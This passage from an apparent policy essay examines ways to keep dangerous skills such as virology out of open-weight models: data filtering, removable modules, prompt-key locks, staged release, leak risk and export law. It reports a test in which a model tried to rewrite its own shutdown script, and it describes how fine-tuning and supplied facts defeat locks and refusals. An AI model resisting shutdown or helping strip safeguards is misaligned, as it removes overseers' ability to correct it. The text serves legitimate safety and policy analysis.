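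An opponent can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy with the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood an opponent who both fine-tuned it and supplied the facts.

A real opponent could automate this by connecting the model to a search engine. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss a web browser when they trained it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with search adds less, because a person could use the same search engine without it. This is a fair argument when the task is looking up a fact, but a weaker one if the hard part is combining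 many papers into a plan.

### Larger models and finer filters

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, and there is little public evidence about filtering in much stronger models. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal. But developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they removed it.

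One way to improve a filter is to remove single words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this with medical text in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured the effect as

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text equally well

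For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. It grew with model size. The slowdown shows how little medicine the model had learned, but an opponent would not repeat the original training. In the fine-tuning test, the model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as one treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the restricted subject.

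Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train the model to be bad at the removed subject. In simplified form, their training program alternates between two kinds of step:

- on ordinary text: θ ← θ − η · ∇L
- after every 50 such steps, once on medical text: θ ← θ + cη · ∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the prediction error, η for the step size and c for the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The model's general ability hardly changed.

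The ratio of 20 is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words. An opponent could also start from another developer's model, which nobody has trained to be bad at medicine. Filtering alone gave even less protection, and the amount of text needed to catch up fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, as the models became nine times larger. These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because this test measured how well models predict medical prose, which is easier to learn than answering expert questions.

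Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering where the missing data are easy to get. They trained models on protein sequences, much as language models are trained on text, but left out viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the omitted proteins restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Filtering, like password locks, therefore protects best when good data on the subject are scarce.

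Fine-tuning costs more for the largest language models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that running and retraining them takes enough computing and expertise to limit this kind of misuse mainly to well-resourced groups.

### Adapters chosen by permission

The simplest way to deliver the missing capability is to train a LoRA adapter on the restricted material and give the adapter only to the vetted laboratories.

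*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for organizations whose staff are allowed to see different records. The system sorts the data by who may read it and trains one adapter on each group of records. When someone asks a question, a small program ranks the adapters by relevance, discards those the person may not use, and attaches the most relevant of the rest. At a hospital, a cardiologist and an accountant could ask the same question about the cost of a visit and get answers based on different records.

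Fleshman and colleagues tested this with pages from 21 websites, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 2.4 on the pages with the right adapter and 15.2 without it. But combining the three most relevant adapters raised it to 25.8, so adapters trained separately may not work well together.

In the hospital, a server enforces the permissions. With downloaded models, the developer would enforce them by deciding who gets each file.

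### Expert modules trained apart

An adapter may be too small to hold a large subject. FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) adds much bigger parts. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer contains several blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them handle each token.

Developers normally train experts together. In FlexOlmo, each owner of private data instead starts from the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it. Because every expert was trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts also work reasonably well together. Each expert has its own row of numbers for the router, so adding or removing an expert means adding or removing that row.

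Shi and colleagues combined a public 7-billion-parameter model with seven experts. The average score on their tests rose from 42.4 to 52.4, with the largest gain in math, from 8.2 to 48.5. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news and had little effect elsewhere.

This would suit the virology laboratories, since each could train an expert on its own unpublished results without sending them to anyone. If a laboratory shared its expert, though, some of the data might leak. The researchers recovered 0.7 percent of the documents they tried to extract from the model with the math expert, compared with 0.1 percent from a model that had never seen them.

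### Confining a subject to removable parts

Both methods assume that the public model has not learned the subject, so imperfect filters are again a problem. With gradient routing, the developer instead trains on all the data but steers what the model learns about the restricted subject into a part of the network that can later be removed.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea. Shilov and colleagues developed a version that is easy to write down. Let r be the removable weights and g all the others. The training program treats text according to its label:

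- restricted text changes only r;
- ordinary text changes only g, with r set to zero;
- text of uncertain status changes both.

The second rule teaches the model to manage without r. After training, the developer sets r to zero for good.

The main attraction of gradient routing is that it can catch restricted text that nobody has labeled. Cloud and colleagues steered only the word "California" into one position in a model's activations, and that position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This is probably because once a part of the network handles a subject well, further training on that subject mostly changes the same part. When they labeled only some of the restricted text, gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering did.

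Shilov and colleagues used their version of gradient routing to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of training to restore it. That was as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient routing kept more of this neighboring knowledge, but the model needed about 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

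GRAM, which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, is the version closest to what the virology developer needs. It adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module had 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

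One training run produced a model that could include any combination of the four subjects. Filtering would have taken a separate run for each combination, or five runs for the five combinations tested. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and this held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Ordinary adapters did about as well when used one at a time but got worse when combined.

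GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the data, the filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training. The GRAM model was as good as one 60 percent of the way through, so it still had a lot of the forbidden knowledge. Their attacks used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a larger attack to recover more. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

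They suggest that developers could delete the restricted modules before publishing a model. The virology developer could then send the virology module to the laboratories.

### Locking and leaving out compared

| | Prompt key | Tiered Language Model | Separate module |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a downloader holds | The whole capability, suppressed | The trained parts, in the wrong places | Whatever the filter or the routing missed |
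| What must stay secret | A short string | A list of swaps, under 1 MB | A file of megabytes to gigabytes |
| Cheapest way in without the secret | Retraining, often on one example | Unknown for skills | Learning the subject from data |
| After a leak | Every copy opens | Every copy opens | Anyone can add the module |
| Extra training | A short fine-tuning run | Roughly 11 percent | Filtering under 1 percent, plus the module |

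A module's size is its most obvious drawback. A FlexOlmo expert works out to about 4.3 billion parameters, or nearly 9 gigabytes. That is still a manageable download, but a module this large takes effort to train. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, one twentieth as many as the public model.

A leaked module does as much harm as a leaked key, and the developer can't recall either. But the developer can improve or replace a module without retraining the public model, which isn't possible with the key of a Tiered Language Model. The developer can also give a laboratory the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Each laboratory's copy could be trained with a different fingerprint, as OML 1.0 does with whole models, although nobody seems to have tested this with modules.

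Locking a capability and leaving it out differ most when nothing leaks. An opponent can still break a lock using only the public file, but if the capability was never in that file, they have to find the knowledge somewhere else.

### What filtering cannot take out

Filtering works on knowledge that comes from particular documents. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* hypothesizes that much of dangerous biology is like this, because it consists of protocols, conditions and results that a model can't simply reason out. The company adds that a capable model might still work out what the filter removed.

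Language models can sometimes infer a fact that no single training document states by combining hints from several. Casper and colleagues therefore ask whether unsafe capabilities could emerge from data that has passed a filter. The experiments so far can't answer this, because the filtered models were too weak to do much reasoning. Results from the protein models suggest that filtering may have little effect on the capability it targets. The largest model had no viral proteins in its training data, yet it predicted the effects of mutations in the influenza family almost as well as the unfiltered model. Either it had learned enough from other proteins, or the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza.

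A developer must also decide before training starts what to remove. If tests of the finished model show that the filter missed something, the only complete remedy is to filter the data again and repeat the training. A developer can, however, add a prompt lock to an existing model.

Filtering does not seem to help much against behavior that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. Almost any fluent model can write insults, so there is no set of rare documents to leave out.

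Computer security is the hardest case because a model needs the same understanding to find a flaw in a program as to fix it or avoid writing it. In each case, it has to understand what the program does with input its author did not expect. GRAM's cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from research papers on the subject. Removing it would not stop a strong programming model from noticing that code fails to check the length of its input. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may separate them cleanly.

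A developer who wants to publish a good programming assistant therefore can't leave this skill out. The developer could still train the model to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a key, but retraining easily unlocked coding ability that had been locked with a password.

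## Opening models in stages: DeepSeek, Thinking Machines and the place of a key

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill from a model without losing a useful one can still decide who gets the model first and when everyone else does. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually, with open weights as a possible last step. Two developers of open-weight models set out policies for staged release in 2026. DeepSeek's policy sets conditions for publishing a model's weights, while Thinking Machines describes the steps that could come before publication. Nothing suggests that either company uses locks, but their policies show what a lock would have to achieve to be useful in a real release process.

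### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek asks in each area what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can make the risk acceptable.

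DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models that people can use only through their developers' servers. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the conditions for each resulting tier. A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept.

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
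|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | An analysis of red lines, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | A documented safety margin below the red line, and the committee's approval |

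DeepSeek sets the tier for each area separately and ignores a model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model like the virology developer's could therefore be an average assistant and still reach L3 in biology.

A model's tier also depends on what other developers publish. If a rival released an open-weight model with better virology skills, the developer's model could drop to L1 without any change to its weights. A series of releases, each slightly weaker than the best open model at the time, would all stay in L1. DeepSeek may be able to detect some of this, because it plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

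A model approved for the hosted service needs separate approval before its weights are released. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tested by the safety organization Concordia AI tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40 percent with them off. The filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. DeepSeek therefore repeats its tests in all four areas with the filters off before it publishes any weights.

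DeepSeek enforces the policy itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from management and from the legal, security, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that outside experts are invited when necessary. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, but the committee that approves the release includes staff with an interest in shipping it. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that such voluntary commitments will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

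### The steps before open weights

Thinking Machines wrote its policy after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company suggests that it could first give a small group of users access to a more capable model through its servers, then offer monitored access to the public, and eventually publish the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning fits between those steps. With a service such as the company's Tinker, customers can train a model on their own data and write their own training procedure, but the weights stay on the provider's machines. This is riskier than only letting customers send prompts, because they could train the model to be more harmful. The provider can still monitor their use, keep its safeguards running and end their access.

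Each step is meant to prepare people for the next. Organizations that defend computer systems can use early access to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organizations for this purpose. With fine-tuning access, vetted defenders can build new tools. For example, the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest trained a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers could also examine the model's internal workings.

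Thinking Machines does not promise that every model will reach the last step. It wants to choose the most open option the evidence supports each time, and expects some models to become safer to publish as society's defenses improve. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one step to the next, though it plans to publish criteria for access and for stopping.

### Testing a model with its safeguards removed

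Since anyone can retrain published weights, developers have begun to attack their own models before release. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. In the main test, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at dangerous biology and at breaking into computer systems in hacking exercises. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk, and at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

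Thinking Machines made versions of both Inkling models that comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related science and hacking. These versions were no more useful for such tasks than open-weight models already available. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling for the company, and two of them covered dangerous science, hacking and attempts by the model to escape control. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

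Both companies therefore judged a model by how much it would add to what was already public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They write that OpenAI chose its own standard with no outside oversight, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. DeepSeek's new policy partly answers that complaint, since each future model will come with a statement of the risks evaluated and the reasons for publishing.

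These tests would need some changes for a locked model. Training a model to comply with harmful requests reveals skills it was refusing to use, but a lock may make the model answer badly instead of refusing. Training it to comply in other subjects might also leave a narrow virology lock in place, because Taylor and colleagues' selectively locked models stayed locked after training on a different task. Wallace and colleagues' approach implies that an evaluator would have to train the model on good virology answers. The evaluator would also need the key.

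Suppose the virology developer gets these scores on a test where guessing gives 25 percent:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Locked, without the key | 27% |
| Locked, with the key | 80% |
| Locked, after the best retraining without the key | 76% |
| Another developer's open model, after the same retraining | 45% |

Someone who only typed questions into the locked model would measure a score of 27 percent and might rate it L1. But an opponent with the file can reach 76 percent, so publishing the locked model would give that opponent 31 points more than the open model offers. If the lock worked well, retraining would raise the score only to about 45 percent, and publication would add almost nothing.

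### Whether a lock would count as a safeguard

For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. A lock in the weights has an advantage over a filter on a server because it comes with every copy. But a lock that opens after training on one example is not useful after release. The measures DeepSeek lists for published weights are more modest. They are mainly documentation and license terms that cover the four kinds of harm, along with the safety training and data filtering it applies to all its models.

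DeepSeek's tests without filters could also overestimate the protection a lock provides. As 赵 describes them, evaluators switch off the protections around the model, but this would leave on a lock trained into the model itself. They would then measure the weak public behavior, and a model with an L3 skill could be rated L1. DeepSeek could avoid this by basing the tier on the model's score with the key, and lowering it only if independent teams fail to unlock the model by retraining.

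When the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). A prompt key leaves the dangerous capability in the model. Releasing the model publicly without its virology module, which only vetted laboratories would hold, comes much closer to removal, provided that filtering or routing has kept virology out of the rest of the weights.

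Thinking Machines does not count refusals as lasting protection for an open-weight model because users can train them away. Most prompt keys have the same weakness, so a lock could become part of the company's release process only if it withstood attempts to remove it through training. The company is interested in reducing dangerous capabilities through the choice of training data or through later training, but calls this an open research question.

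A Tiered Language Model should be rated "unknown" today, because nobody has measured whether retraining the public arrangement recovers a keyed skill. A policy that widens access only when the evidence supports it can't treat missing evidence as a pass.

### What a key adds

If someone does build a lock that withstands retraining, the virology developer could let everyone download the model but give only vetted laboratories the key. This would add a step between hosted fine-tuning and open weights, though the alternatives are simpler.

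| Option | Public gets the assistant | Laboratories can keep their data in-house | Developer can end access | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for everyone | On the developer's servers | No | Yes | One account, until the developer closes it |
| Locked weights and a key | As a download | Yes | No | The virology skill in every copy |
| Full weights sent only to the laboratories | On the developer's servers | Yes | No | The whole model |
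| Waiting to publish | On the developer's servers | No | Yes | Nothing beyond hosted use |

The main advantage over hosted access is private use. Thinking Machines thinks hosted fine-tuning already provides most of the benefits of openness, and that is probably true for many customers. But a laboratory that isn't allowed to send its data out gets very little from hosted fine-tuning.

Running a model locally also protects a laboratory from suddenly losing access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A laboratory with its own copy and a key would have kept working, but a government with good reason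 to stop it would have been unable to.

A locked release gives the public an assistant that they can run and adapt now, rather than after the virology skill has become safe to publish. But the developer can't withdraw the file once it is public, whereas it can keep a model on its server if the evidence turns out worse than expected. Opponents can work on the public file for years, using attacks that nobody knew about when the developer tested it. It is therefore much easier to promise that a lock will last six months than that it will last ten years.

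A developer that can leave virology out of its public model has less need to put that knowledge behind a secret key, because it can send the laboratories a separate virology module.

### Vetting, issuing and taking back keys

A key-based step would need an office to run it. Hosted services already do part of that office's work when they vet customers for early access.

Developers would have to vet a laboratory's computer security, its staff and everyone to whom it gives an account, as well as its intentions. A careful developer would also ask why hosted access is not enough, because each laboratory that holds the key is another place from which it could leak. Özcan and colleagues compare restricted weights with medical databases that only approved researchers can use, but say that applying the idea to AI would take careful new design.

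SudoLM's key fits on a scrap of paper and a Tiered Language Model's fits in an email, so both are easy to issue and to steal. Storing the key in secure hardware that lets staff use it without reading it would reduce the risk of theft. The contract should also restrict publication of the unlocked model's answers, since an attacker can use them as training examples.

With SudoLM or a Tiered Language Model, the developer could not tell who leaked a key, because all key holders at the same level share it. A laboratory that knows this has less reason to guard its copy. Modules with separate fingerprints might restore that incentive.

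Revocation is the weakest part of the scheme, because a laboratory can keep its key and its unlocked weights. If the laboratory refuses to delete them, the developer can sue or withhold a key to its next model. A developer that releases a new model every few months would at least limit how long an old key gives access to its best work. Thinking Machines lists the power to revoke access as one reason hosted fine-tuning is less risky than publication, and a developer would give up most of that power at a key-based step.

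### How soon a key might leak

A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of key holders. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each key holder has a chance p of leaking the key in a given year, and that leaks are independent of one another. With n key holders over t years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 1 percent, 20 key holders have a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, in one year.

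| Key holders | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

The 1 percent figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it. For 200 laboratories to be as safe together as 20, each would have to cut its yearly chance of a leak from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

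Leaks would not be independent either. Laboratories may use the same software, so one flaw could expose many of them at once. For a given risk per laboratory, this makes it less likely that any leak occurs. If all 200 always leaked together or not at all, the yearly chance of a leak would be 1 percent. But thieves would want the key to a famous model and could target the least careful laboratory, so the risk per laboratory might be well above 1 percent.

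The same formula applies to stolen accounts on a hosted service, but the developer can close a stolen account within hours of noticing it, while a leaked key permanently unlocks every copy of the model. The formula also leaves out attackers who unlock the model by retraining it. With most prompt keys, retraining would be by far the greater risk, and even perfect vetting of laboratories would not reduce it.

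Given these numbers, staged release works better with short stages and few key holders. If the developer expects to publish the key after a year, it may accept an 18 percent risk that at least one of 20 laboratories will leak it early. With 200 laboratories, the key would probably leak before the year was over.

### When to publish the key

Publishing the key would turn a locked model into an ordinary open-weight one, and nobody would need to download it again. A developer that plans to do this should state, when it publishes the weights, its rule for releasing the key.

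A fixed date is easy to check and gives defenders a deadline, but it doesn't depend on what happens in the meantime. DeepSeek's comparison with other open models suggests a better rule, which is to publish the key once another open-weight model outperforms the developer's own in the locked subject. By then opponents can get the skill more easily from the other model, and the lock mostly hinders honest users. The weakness of this rule is that the least careful developer sets the timing. If a rival publishes a dangerous model, publishing the key will soon make a second one available, although the second probably adds little.

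The developer may also want to keep selling keys after the safety reason is gone. An outside trustee could hold a copy of the key and decide when the condition is met, and could still release the key if the company failed. But the key could also leak from the trustee.

If a key leaks early, and opponents have it but most defenders don't, publishing it would let defenders study the threat and use the same skill. It would also give the skill to people who had never found the leaked copy. The argument for publishing is fairly strong for hacking, because defenders can use the model to repair software. In virology, an answer may help someone cause harm much sooner than it helps anyone develop a vaccine, so the developer might do better to warn other key holders and governments privately.

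### Export rules and the EU AI Act

A license may contain little about strangers who download a file, but governments can regulate the developer who publishes it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of very large models to the export control list. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, it exempted "published" weights, which were available to the public with no limits on further sharing. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

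The public weights of a locked model would probably fall under the exception, but the secret key would not, because the developer gives it only to selected laboratories. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a "release" of technology. Giving a foreign laboratory a module of secret weights could therefore count as an export. Giving the module to a foreign researcher at a laboratory in Boston could also count as one, since US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country.

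A key that contains no weights is harder to classify. Under section 734.19 of the US regulations, if sending some software abroad requires a license, so does knowingly sending the information that unlocks it, such as a password or decryption key. The definition refers to encrypted software, so it fits SECNEURON, which encrypts a model's neurons, better than it fits a prompt key or a list of swaps, neither of which decrypts anything.

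By comparison, the law on hosted models is unsettled. Users of a hosted model never see its weights, and Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat answers sent over the internet as a release of the model. An analysis in Lawfare found it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Still, the June order to Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department can restrict a named model by letter, without adding it to a public list. If the department sent such a letter to the virology developer, the developer could stop issuing keys but could not disable the ones already abroad.

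Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A key that users could not bypass would be a new chokepoint of this kind, and governments would be tempted to decide which foreign universities may have a key.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some open models from part of its paperwork. Article 53 limits this exemption to models with public weights and a free and open-source license that permits people to use, change and share them. A model whose virology module stays secret may not qualify, because some of its weights aren't public. A Tiered Language Model would have a stronger case for the exemption, though a regulator could reasonably question whether people have access to a capability they can't run.

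The exemption would hardly matter for the most powerful models, because it excludes those with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test for serious risks and reduce them, whether or not they publish the weights. The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission endorsed in 2025 mentions staged access as one possible safeguard, but it expects safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and most prompt keys tested so far would not.

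### Who should hold the keys

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations want release conditions to become stricter as models become more capable. They suggest that, in high-stakes fields, developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They see this as a way to save openness, since a single disaster with an open model could turn the public against all open models. They also want common standards, so that release decisions no longer rest with each developer. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that governments should neither ban open models nor exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

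Critics of restricted access have mostly written about export controls and closed models, but several of their objections also apply to keys. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, "destroying the core of open access". A key-based release needs the same checks, but it does less damage because they apply only to the locked skill and everyone can still download the rest.

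Another article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws, and if American developers stop publishing theirs, they will turn to Chinese ones. A university in a poor country might struggle to pass a vetting process designed for wealthy laboratories. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for a healthy mix of open and proprietary models, so that defensive tools can spread widely. Locking an open model's hacking skills would withhold them from small organizations that want to test their own systems.

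Thinking Machines fears that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI will concentrate in a few companies. A developer that issues keys would decide which laboratories can do the most advanced work, and could refuse its competitors or charge whatever it liked. Having someone independent of the developer decide who gets a key would help with this problem, but it would not give outsiders the expertise.

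Safety research could suffer too. Thinking Machines writes that researchers know how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights directly. With a locked model, they could study the public behavior and try to break the lock, but would need a key to examine how the restricted skill works. Developers could spread power more widely by giving keys to many independent researchers, universities and small defenders, but in the illustration above, going from 20 key holders to 200 would raise the chance of a leak within a year from 18 to 87 percent.
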